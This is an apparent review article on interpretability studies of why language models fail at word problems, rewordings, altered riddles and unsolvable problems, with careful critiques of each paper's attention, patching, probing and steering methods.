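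They chose the heads on factual questions and then applied the mask to four other tasks, including two collections of word problems with distractors. Averaged over the tasks, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy the models had lost. On Shi and colleagues' distracted word problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64% without the irrelevant sentence, 47% with it, and 59% with both the sentence and the mask. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 66%, 38% and 51%. When the team computed intrusion scores separately for each task, nine or ten of the top ten heads were the same as on the factual questions.

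The average depends somewhat on which conditions it includes. For the task that uses medical questions, the paper's main result is a recovery of 63%, but an appendix that averages a common set of conditions gives 45%. With the lower figure, the overall mean would be about 52%. The mask also requires the part of the prompt to block to be specified in advance, so it doesn't help a model identify irrelevant sentences itself.

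It is also unclear why the mask works on word problems. On the factual questions used to find the heads, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45, and masking ten of the heads raised it by only about 0.01. Yet on word problems with distractors, the mask recovered 71% of the accuracy the model had lost. The mechanism found in factual recall can hardly explain the whole gain. In word problems, the mask may help mainly by keeping the distractor's numbers or suggested operations out of the written steps.

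The team also replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with its state from a run without distractors, at every generated token. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. But in three of the four models they used layer 30, close to the end of the network, where the state already contains most of what the model needs to choose its next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, only two of the 32 layers come after layer 30. One would expect a patch this late to recover nearly all the lost accuracy, so the result gives little information about where the damage began.

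The intrusion heads and the planning heads that Qu and Gomes found lie at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the 20 strongest intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, while the selected planning heads in Llama-3.3-70B all lie between 29% and 45% of the way through. The intrusion heads stand out when a model recalls a fact, and the planning heads when it starts a misguided step in a calculation. An irrelevant clause can thus affect several parts of the computation, and it may have no single point of entry.

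### Words that become likelier because they appeared before

Models have a more general tendency to repeat what is in their prompt, which Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call *contextual entrainment* in *Llama See, Llama Do*. After "Japan is in Asia", a model is more likely to complete "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Asia". The context doesn't have to be related to the question. Adding even a single random word, such as "Promotion", makes the model more likely to output that word. The probabilities of such words typically rise by a factor of 10 to 100, although from very low starting values.

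The researchers trained a mask to find heads that reduce this effect when switched off. For questions about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, the mask selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. Without a distracting context, the wrong capital ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next tokens. With the context, it rose to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads dropped it back to about 1,290th. The model still did well on most other tasks.

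None of these 36 heads is among the 20 strongest intrusion heads in the same model. This is only weak evidence that the two groups differ, since 36 heads chosen at random would include an average of just 0.7 of those 20. Their locations are stronger evidence, because only 3 of the 36 are in the last third of the network, where most of the intrusion heads are. Raising the probability of a word from the prompt therefore seems to be at least partly a separate process from lowering support for the right answer.

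Niu's team found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each type of fact. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) looked for heads common to many types and measured the effect on whole sentences. When a sentence had appeared in the prompt, the average log-probability of its tokens rose by 2.02 across six models, making each token about 7.5 times as likely on average. Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads reduced the rise to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

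With these shared heads turned off, accuracy on questions preceded by a distracting fact rose from 60.7% to 64.5%. This improvement is modest given that entrainment fell by almost half, so repetition probably accounts for only part of the distraction. Entrainment was also weaker in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the increase in log-probability on a set of opinion questions was 3.91 in the smallest model and 3.35 in the largest. As model size increased, the context had more influence on the probability of sentences that did not appear in it. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models respond more to topic and style and less to the exact words.

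In the kiwi problem, entrainment would make "5" more likely to appear in the solution, but it wouldn't explain why the model subtracts it. It also can't explain the difference between Qu and Gomes's filler and distractor prompts, since both contain the same number and should make the model more likely to repeat it. Entrainment may well contribute to the small loss of accuracy from a stray number in a neutral clause, but the larger loss from the distractor's misleading content needs a different explanation.

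### Following the distractor into the written reasoning

Once a model writes "88 − 5 = 83", it can use the 83 in later steps without attending to the original clause again. A measurement made while the model reads the question would miss this second way the clause can affect the answer.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to distractors in correct and incorrect solutions. The distractors are mathematical-looking details added to simple arithmetic problems. For instance, a problem about a cat and a dog also gives a probability that the animals have certain weights. Strong attention to the distractor was far more common in incorrect solutions than in correct ones.

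This correlation could arise in several ways. The attention may cause the error, or an especially confusing distractor may both attract attention and lead to errors. The model may also make its mistake early and then keep returning to the distractor because its reasoning now refers to it. Lee and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes attend to a distractor in order to dismiss it.

Their tests on a wider range of tasks have the same ambiguity. Models wrote longer reasoning and were less accurate when a distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra text wasn't simply a response to longer input. Lee's team infers that models check whether similar-looking distractors are relevant. That may be right, but after checking, a model could either dismiss the distractor or make a mistake.

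Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, provide causal evidence, although for images. They added objects to photographs, for example a birdcage to a picture of a vehicle, and asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to identify the main object. Another language model listed the visual features mentioned in the written reasoning and recorded whether each belonged to the main object or to a distractor.

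For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, accuracy was above 97% when distractors accounted for less than 20% of these features and close to zero when they accounted for more than half. This alone could mean that the model had already chosen the wrong object and was describing it to justify its choice. To test this, the team blocked the final answer's tokens from attending to the distractor features in the reasoning, and accuracy rose. Accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the main object's features instead.

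The answer therefore depends on features that the model has restated in its reasoning, and restated distractors harm performance. The experiment doesn't show why the model mentioned them. Image classification is also an easy case for this kind of test, because a feature such as "metal bars" directly supports one answer. In a word problem, the distractor may already have changed an intermediate result. For example, if the model has already subtracted five kiwis and written 83, blocking attention to "smaller than average" wouldn't undo the subtraction.

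The same study also added irrelevant sentences to the text of geometry problems. These sentences made the reasoning longer and less accurate, much as they do in text-only models. Adding objects to the images also lowered accuracy but did not lengthen the reasoning. Results about visual distractors may therefore not fully apply to written ones.

### Does attention to a distractor mean that the model uses it?

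The amount of attention on an irrelevant clause can't show where the clause enters the computation, because a model has to read the clause both to subtract five and to write "five were smaller, but they still count". In Qu and Gomes's scores, 163 heads read the distractor clause in a way that favoured using it, and 134 read it in a way that worked against using it. Adding up attention alone would treat both groups alike.

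Low attention to an irrelevant sentence doesn't prove that the sentence is harmless either. In the factual prompts that Kukreja's team studied, the heads that locate relevant text gave almost no attention to the irrelevant sentence, but support for the right answer still fell because the sentence affected the computation by other routes.

Blocking attention gives better evidence than measuring it, provided the experiment covers both successes and failures. If a model's answer changes from 185 to 190 when certain heads can no longer attend to the clause, those heads were helping to turn the clause into a subtraction. If the answer changes from 190 to 185, they were helping to keep the clause out of the calculation. Blocking every head at once would be less informative, because a model that can't read the clause at all would probably just solve the problem without it.

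Qu and Gomes's 134 opposing heads would be good candidates for such a test. Doubling the heads' output strengthened everything they do, but a mask like the one from Kukreja's team could block only what they read from the distractor clause. The mask would have to avoid redistributing the blocked attention to other tokens, since that strengthens what the heads read elsewhere. If the model then failed problems it normally solves despite a distractor, this would show that it resists distractors partly by attending to them.

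## Why does rewording a problem change the answer?

Small open-weight models often solve one version of a problem and fail another when the only difference is "$5" versus "5 dollars". Unlike a distractor clause, this change adds nothing that a model could misuse. The new wording may lead the model into a different calculation, or the same calculation may go wrong because its inputs are slightly different. The model's answer may also have been unstable from the start, so that any small change could have changed it.

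### Where two wordings part ways

Han and colleagues made 677 pairs, each with an original GSM8K problem and a reworded version. The rewording changed the names in 341 pairs and the number format in the other 336, such as "60 percent" for "60%". The team counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but failed the reworded version.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
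| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| First divergent layer: flips / other pairs | 9.1 / 11.6 | 13.0 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 19.5 |
| Flips that patching reversed | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Class | Distributed | Localised | Entangled |
| Best repair rate | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

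The logit lens showed the two runs' top tokens diverging about two layers earlier, on average, in pairs that flipped than in pairs that did not. This difference is a weak predictor for any single pair. When one pair of each kind is picked at random, the flipped pair diverges earlier in only 54% to 61% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Changing number formats also caused more flips than changing names, so the earlier divergence may partly reflect the type of edit.

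The team also measured how much the two runs' predictions differed at each layer. In Mistral, this difference was about 1.7 times as large in flips as in stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because runs that give different answers must end with different predictions.

For the patching experiment, the researchers took the first 60 flips from each model. They copied the states of the changed tokens from the original run into the reworded run, one layer at a time, and counted a case as recovered if a patch at any layer restored the right answer. They call failures *localised* if more than half recover. If fewer than a tenth recover, they call the failures *distributed* if switching off attention fixes more cases than switching off MLP layers, and *entangled* if it fixes fewer.

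### Are the three classes real?

Each class contains exactly one model, so any difference between the models could look like a difference between kinds of failure. The distinction between distributed and entangled failures also rests on small differences. Switching off attention in a single layer fixed 27 of Mistral's 60 cases, and switching off an MLP layer fixed 21. For Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. These gaps of six and five cases could easily be due to chance.

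The low recovery rates are also suspicious because patches at the earliest layers should recover nearly every case in every model, since they amount to giving the model the original prompt. They recovered almost none in Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that the patches didn't restore the original information. One possible cause is that the paper's formula copies states between identical positions, but "$5" and "5 dollars" put the number at different positions. The labels "distributed" and "entangled" may then describe patches that failed for technical reasons.

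Llama's high rate is easier to reach than it looks, because each case gets 32 chances. Suppose that a patch merely jolted the model and had a 4% chance of tipping it into the right answer. With 32 independent attempts, the share of recovered cases would be

1 − 0.96³² ≈ 0.73

which is close to the observed 72%. Patches at neighbouring layers aren't independent, so this is only a warning about the measure. But the ablation results point the same way. On average, a flip in Llama could be fixed by switching off attention in any one of nearly six layers, or the MLP in any one of about five. A failure that so many different disturbances can undo has no obvious location. The wrong answer may simply have been only slightly ahead of the right one.

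Han and colleagues tested the classes by trying to repair the failures. Steering the models' internal states towards those produced by the original wording fixed 27 of 222 flips in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. Fine-tuning a few selected layers worked about as well. Llama's localised failures were the easiest to fix, as the team had predicted, but the lead over Qwen is small enough to be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report a control that steers in a random direction.

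### How many flips would happen anyway?

Han's definition counts answers that go from right to wrong but not those that go from wrong to right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, counted both. They compared each model's answer to the original GSM8K wording with its most common answer across several paraphrases. Out of every 1,000 problems, Llama-3 8B solved about 778 in the original wording. Its most common answer across the paraphrases was wrong on 85 of these and right on 52 others, a net loss of 33. Counting only the losses would make the harm from rewording look more than twice as large as it was.

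Some answers change even when the wording stays the same. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), sending the same requests to a model in a different order changed the grade on 1.3% to 1.6% of GSM8K problems, because the order affects how the software groups requests and rounds numbers. This rate is far below Han's flip rates, but it is a minimum, and a harmless edit to the text may change more answers.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how to estimate such a floor when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. They draw two groups of answers from repeated attempts at the same unchanged question, treat them as "before" and "after", and measure how much they differ by chance. They then subtract this chance difference from the effect of a real edit. When they put nonsense words before questions, many models' average accuracy barely changed, but individual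 questions got easier or harder. The questions a model had answered inconsistently before the edit tended to change most.

The same baselines would make the internal measurements more informative. Researchers could trace cases where rewording corrects a wrong answer and check whether the two versions also diverge early. They could also copy states from the failed original into the successful rewording and see how often the error returns. If the results matched those for ordinary right-to-wrong flips, the measurements would reflect unstable problems in general rather than damage from a particular wording.

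Han's flip rates are also hard to reconcile with other results. In Faghih's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.0% of the original problems and averaged 84.8% across all wordings, although the paraphrases changed far more than a currency sign. If the model had also solved 91.0% of Han's originals, a flip rate of 39.6% for number formats would mean it solved at most 60.4% of the reworded problems, even if it solved all those it had failed before. The samples and prompts differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

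Faulty scoring could produce a gap of this size. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open-weight systems on problems with quantities rewritten in exactly equivalent forms. When the problems used scientific notation, the automatic scoring program marked only 1.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers correct because it didn't accept answers written like "1.494 × 10⁴". Once it accepted them, the score was 98.8%. Han and colleagues don't describe checking for this kind of scoring error.

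Some of Atta-Duncan's failures remained after the correction. Writing small whole numbers as words changed at most 3 answers in 1,000, but writing decimals as fractions lowered the Qwen3.5 models' scores by 6 to 8 points. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when lengths and volumes were given in smaller units. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres but then answered 3,630 metres. It either didn't plan the conversion to metres or didn't carry it out. Of its 301 remaining errors with converted units, 265 were off by an exact power of ten.

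### Do symbols, words and code reach the same neurons?

The form of a problem can greatly affect a model's accuracy, even on a single multiplication. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B the same 2,520 products in three forms. The model solved 73.3% as Python code, 48.2% as word problems and 21.0% as plain symbols.

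The researchers wanted to know whether the model calculates differently in each form. They looked at neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer. Each neuron has a fixed output vector V, and its activation H depends on how well the input matches a pattern that the neuron learned in training. The layer's output is the sum

H₁V₁ + H₂V₂ + H₃V₃ + …

Earlier research suggested that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each make a certain kind of answer more likely. For 44 + 58, one neuron might boost numbers from 95 to 105 and another numbers ending in 2. Together they single out 102, although neither neuron computes the sum.

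The team ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B by their effect on the answer, separately for each of the three forms. The three lists overlapped most when each contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less when they were longer, so the most important neurons are the most likely to be shared across forms.

Two experiments tested whether the model needs the shared neurons. In the first, the researchers left a few hundred shared neurons per layer intact and replaced the activations of all other neurons in these layers with averages. The model kept almost all of its preference for the right answer in addition and subtraction. In the second, they averaged out only the shared neurons, and that preference collapsed. Averaging out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

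Naganna's team then took calculations that the model solved in one form and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from about 50 of these neurons per layer fixed more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying them from random neurons fixed almost none. The team concludes that the model handles the different forms with the same circuit in different states.

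The first part of that conclusion is well supported for the late layers, but the transfer doesn't show what caused the failures. The copied neurons sit just before the output and help produce the answer. If a wrong number had entered the failed run much earlier, copying them would still supply the right answer, since the successful run had already computed it. Copying from a run with different numbers would help test this. If the model then output that run's answer, the transfer would mainly be delivering a finished result. The researchers describe such a control but discuss results only for random neurons.

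The cause may well lie earlier, in how the model brings the numbers and the operation to the answer position. As Naganna and colleagues note, Mamidanna's team found that the few attention routes that suffice for bare sums fail on word problems and code. The shared neurons also behave somewhat differently in each form. On average, only 30.6% of them fitted the same set of heuristic types in all three forms, although the sets overlapped considerably. These findings all concern single operations that the model answers directly with a number below 1,000.

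### One algorithm or many heuristics?

A general procedure for addition, such as adding column by column and carrying, works for numbers of any length and in either order. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Google's Gemma-2-2B has such a procedure. They sorted additions into 64 types by how many digits each number has, from one to eight, and used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for each type.

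The important attention heads differed between sums of equally long numbers, sums with a single-digit number, and other sums. The researchers called these differences sharp transitions between algorithms. Their evidence was weaker than that description implies, because they compared only attention heads, assuming that MLP layers mainly store facts. Cheng's and Naganna's teams later traced much of the calculation to MLP layers.

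A follow-up, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), included the MLP layers. Sun scored about 79,000 connections between components by how much removing each one worsened the output, then compared the rankings for 64 types of addition. Grouping types whose rankings correlate at 0.6 or more gives about five families. A threshold of 0.4 gives a single family, and one close to 1 puts every type in its own family. The number of "algorithms" therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

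Accuracy provides firmer evidence against a general procedure. Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 points depending on whether the longer number came first. Sun also found that another small model, phi-1.5, did much worse on expressions built from "not" and "True" or "False" when he added parentheses that don't affect the result. In both cases the failures coincided with differences in the circuit, but he concedes that different circuits can implement the same procedure.

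Later research made such comparisons harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that the circuit a researcher finds varies with the sample of prompts, even when the task stays the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduces this variation with a better method but still finds different circuits for different sentence templates of one task. Wording therefore seems to affect which components matter, but researchers comparing two wordings should first measure how much the circuits differ between two samples of the same wording.

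The results on addition and on form-invariant neurons are compatible. Naganna's team varied the form of problems with small numbers, while Sun varied only the length of the numbers. A model can use the same heuristics for symbols, stories and code without having a procedure that extends to eight-digit numbers.

A model that uses a general algorithm should reach the right result for any numbers, provided it has chosen the right operation and retrieved the numbers correctly. A model that uses a bag of heuristics can do both and still fail because too few of its neurons promote the correct answer for that particular pair of numbers. When diagnosing a wrong answer, changing the numbers can therefore reveal execution failures that rewording the problem would miss.

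### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

Some models answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes this mistake depends on the prompt's format. The model got the comparison wrong when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, but got it right when the prompt had just "Answer:" at the end.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of by their overall value, which may make such comparisons error-prone. Digit-by-digit representation can't fully explain this error, since the digits are the same in both prompts. The model is also generally weak at comparing numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), it was right in only 55% of comparisons between numbers in different notations,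 barely better than guessing.

Sandoval reports that copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from the successful prompt into the failing one corrected the answer, and that copying in the other direction produced the error. He also makes the much stranger claim that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough, seven are never enough, and odd-numbered heads never help. He infers that even and odd heads may have different functions in transformers.

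There is no good reason to expect such a division between even and odd heads. A head's number is a label, and training doesn't treat even and odd numbers differently. Llama's heads come in groups of four that share part of their computation, but each group contains two even and two odd heads.

The paper also contradicts itself. One passage says the repair needs all 32 heads, and another says eight are enough. A chart shows single even heads succeeding, while the text says seven or fewer always fail. Sandoval writes that he tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take more than 6.5 million runs, but he reports a total of "more than 3,000" trials and four to five hours of computing.

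The 1,000 repetitions behind the main result add little evidence, because the model always picks its most likely next token and so repeats essentially the same calculation. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the repair worked on one of those two, yet the paper reports a success rate of 80%. A fair test would use many pairs of numbers and compare the even-numbered heads with random sets of eight heads, each mixing even-numbered and odd-numbered ones.

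Another possible explanation is that the model misinterprets "9.11". Sandoval describes an earlier investigation that used a tool called Monitor and linked the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, so the error may partly be a recognition failure, in which the model compares positions in a text instead of decimals. To test this, a researcher could ask about the same two numbers once as prices and once as chapter and verse, then check which of the two resulting internal states is closer to the one the ambiguous question produces in each format.

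## When a familiar problem is altered, does the model miss the change or fail to act on it?

In a popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse may represent the new text as the old riddle, which would be a recognition failure. Or it may represent "Monday" correctly and apply the old trick anyway, which would be a planning failure.

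### Old solutions to new problems

An altered problem can be harder as well as less familiar. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues made small edits to 279 competition problems, producing two new versions of each. The original method still works for the "simple" version but fails for the "hard" one. Both versions have a new answer, so a memorised answer is wrong. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

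Some of the drop on the hard versions occurs because the annotators' changes require harder mathematics. The team therefore inspected 20 errors on problems that a model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. Sometimes a model gave the result that the original problem required, even though the prompt didn't contain that problem.

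Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 classic logic puzzles to make 149 variants with new answers. They report that models scored near-perfectly on the original puzzles but much lower on the variants, where OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%, and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The title refers to cases in which a model confidently repeats a memorised solution that no longer fits. The team says these cases are among the main sources of error, but its error categories, such as "unsupported assumption" and "insufficient evidence", don't show how many errors came from memory.

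Some of the variants also contain new traps. In one familiar puzzle, a dog crosses a river without using a bridge or getting wet, because the river has frozen. The variant takes place on a hot, rainy day, and the dog doesn't wet its fur, apparently because it has none. A solver could notice the heat and rule out ice but still miss the trick about the fur.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick, so that a plain reading gave the answer. These variants were meant to be easier than the originals. Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

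| | Real riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the look-alikes easier, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores. In 90.8% of their errors on look-alikes, the models relied on a trick when a plain reading was enough.

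The team also tested whether the models had memorised the real riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the look-alike. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of solving the look-alike by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

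However, memorising a riddle doesn't always lead to this error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved far more of the look-alikes. So even if the wrong answer comes from memory, something else must determine whether a model gives it.

None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them. In the Phantom Recall test, o3, which reasons at length before it replies, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But these are two different models, so extended reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

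### Why these errors don't prove a recognition failure

The results on look-alikes are consistent with models mistaking the new text for the old riddle. But a model could also detect the change and infer that the person asking still wants a clever answer, because "How is that possible?" implies that something seems impossible, and riddle-style questions usually have a trick.

The scoring rules for The Riddle Riddle accept an answer that fits this second explanation. In the paper's version of the cowboy riddle, the man arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. One accepted answer is that the horse is called Sunday and the man left on the day Monday. This answer accounts for the altered day but still uses the old trick. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models don't check whether the content of a question calls for a trick. That conclusion is compatible with either kind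 of failure.

This would be hard to settle by comparing the model's internal states for the two versions. The states after "Friday" and "Monday" will differ simply because the words differ. The researcher needs to know whether the model represents the fact that the second version has nothing to explain, and this fact takes a different form in each riddle.

Problems with a deleted or contradictory premise are easier to study because the same yes-or-no label, whether the problem can be solved, applies to all of them. Researchers can train a probe to predict that label from a model's internal state, then compare the prediction with what the model writes.

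### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted a necessary number from GSM8K problems. DeepSeek R1 pointed out the gap and declined to answer in 16.5% of cases, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for OpenAI's o1. R1's replies averaged 3,246 tokens, up from 1,226 for the intact problems. They found that reasoning models often identify the missing premise early but don't settle on that conclusion, and keep rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

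These are older models, and in Golsefid's more recent test, all four models flagged at least 92% of deleted premises. Still, when a model writes that a number is missing and then makes one up, it must have recognised the gap at some point.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that five open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, recognize when a problem lacks information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems. When they didn't, they either invented the missing details or kept generating text until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

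The researchers interrupted these failed attempts at paragraph breaks or at the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had reached the token limit, the models then correctly declined to answer. When the researchers instead asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained the reason correctly in both kinds of failure.

The request for an explanation reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a good reply doesn't show that the model had already found it. The request for an immediate answer is a fairer test. But a long attempt can be interrupted at many points, and a single "I don't know" may be enough for the problem to count.

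At these interruptions, the models declined less often and less confidently in failed attempts than in successful ones. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the models recognise the problem as unanswerable but aren't confident enough to act on it. It could also mean that recognition was weaker in the failed attempts.

The team also trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems while the model was reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose steadily and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. But the probes averaged their predictions over all the tokens so far, and averaging more noisy predictions improves accuracy even if the signal in the model stays the same, so the rise is weak evidence that the model's recognition of unanswerable problems improves as it reasons.

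### One probe for the truth, another for the verdict

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes because a single probe can't show whether the model's written verdict follows from what the probe detects. The *knowledge* probe predicts whether a problem is actually solvable. The *verbalisation* probe predicts whether the model treats the problem as solvable in its written solution, as judged by another language model. Both probes use internal states from 20 tokens spread evenly through the model's text.

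The team used 313 solvable competition problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, made by removing or contradicting necessary information. One altered problem was to count the licence plates with two different letters and two different digits, with the added condition that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170 despite the contradiction. The knowledge probe classified this problem as unsolvable, but the verbalisation probe indicated that the model was treating it as solvable.

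The table shows the results for five of the seven models. The knowledge probe's AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random unsolvable problem higher than a random solvable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the angle between the two probes' directions.

| Model | Knowledge AUC | Verbalisation AUC | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
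| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 75° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 68° |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 62° |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 60° |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 50° |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that the models represent knowledge and verbalisation separately. The two directions differ, but they are far from independent. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always form an angle close to 90°.

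Some of the difference may also be noise, since two estimates of the same direction rarely match exactly. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) estimated a direction in another model by two methods, and the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.85. Less accurate probes should give noisier directions, which may partly explain why the two models with the lowest knowledge AUC also have the two lowest cosine similarities.

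### What the two probes show about fabricated answers

When given unsolvable problems, the models sometimes declined to answer and sometimes made up a solution. The verbalisation scores differed more between these two kinds of reply than the knowledge scores did. The two probes' scores were also less closely correlated when a model made up a solution. In Gemma, for example, the correlation was 0.30 for made-up solutions and 0.53 when it declined. The team concludes that fabrication mainly reflects a change in verbalisation, not in knowledge.

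The first of these results follows partly from how the researchers trained the probes. They trained the verbalisation probe to separate these two kinds of reply, but gave the knowledge probe the same label, "unsolvable", for both, so its training did not teach it the difference. Still, the knowledge signal stays fairly similar when the model fabricates an answer, which is evidence against the signal being absent in those cases.

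Prompting gave a similar result. When the researchers told Gemma in the prompt that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the verbalisation probe's prediction changed alone in 55.2% of cases, and the knowledge probe's changed alone in 8.4%. The probes' training again favours this outcome. The researchers pooled replies to different prompts, and a problem's true solvability doesn't depend on the prompt, so the knowledge probe learned to ignore the prompt.

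The effect of prompts on the replies themselves is better evidence. A follow-up paper, *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), measured how often a solvability probe agreed with the written verdict on unsolvable problems. The two agreed in 27.1% of Gemma's English replies when the prompt only asked for a solution, and in 76.2% when it also allowed the answer "unsolvable".

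This second prompt doesn't indicate whether a particular problem is solvable. Many of the fabricated answers may therefore come from a model following the prompt by producing a number, which would be an expression failure. But mentioning the option may also lead the model to check for a flaw it would otherwise have missed.

### Pushing a model to decline

The team also used steering to test whether the directions affect the replies. Steering Qwen3-4B-Instruct strongly along the verbalisation direction, or along both directions combined, made it decline 60% to 80% of the solvable problems as well, compared with about 1% without steering.

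The researchers then applied the push only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 50% that the problem was unsolvable. The model now declined more of the unsolvable problems and still answered most of the solvable ones. However, the researchers used the probe to choose when to push, and the push may only have made the model more likely to decline. The experiment shows that the probe's output can help determine when a model should decline, but not that the model normally uses the same information.

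In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, steering changed the internal states as intended but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined. The researchers conclude that the steering directions don't control the decision to decline in those two models.

As Xiros and colleagues summarise it, *Confidence Is Not Competence* by Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reports a similar result. The team found a direction that encodes a model's belief about whether a problem is solvable, but steering along it didn't change the final answers. They infer that the model has an "assessor", which judges the problem, and a separate "executor", which works out the solution. They also found that assessment involves many dimensions of the internal state, while execution involves fewer.

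If they are right, a model could correctly judge a problem to be unsolvable and still produce a solution, because the judgement doesn't affect the part that does the solving. But steering would also have no effect if the probe had found something that correlates with solvability but that the model doesn't use. And since steering worked in two Qwen models, the separation can't be complete in every model.

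### Does the probe read the model's judgement or the edit?

In these experiments, every unsolvable problem is an edited version of a solvable one. A probe trained on the true labels could therefore succeed by detecting traces of the edit in the model's state, such as awkward wording, a missing number, a contradictory clause at the end, or a departure from the usual text of a well-known competition problem. It could do so even if the model had never worked out that the problem has no solution.

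Testing the probe on new problems doesn't remove this possibility, because the same kinds of edit produced those problems. Merin's probe shows how easily this can happen, since it could read even the colour of irrelevant benches from a model's state.

Wording alone can also reveal what type of question is being asked. Nabi compared mathematical questions with factual ones of similar length, and a classifier given only word frequencies told them apart with 96% accuracy. Mathematical and factual questions differ much more in vocabulary than two versions of one problem do, so this result shows that a probe could rely on wording, but not how large that risk is for solvability probes.

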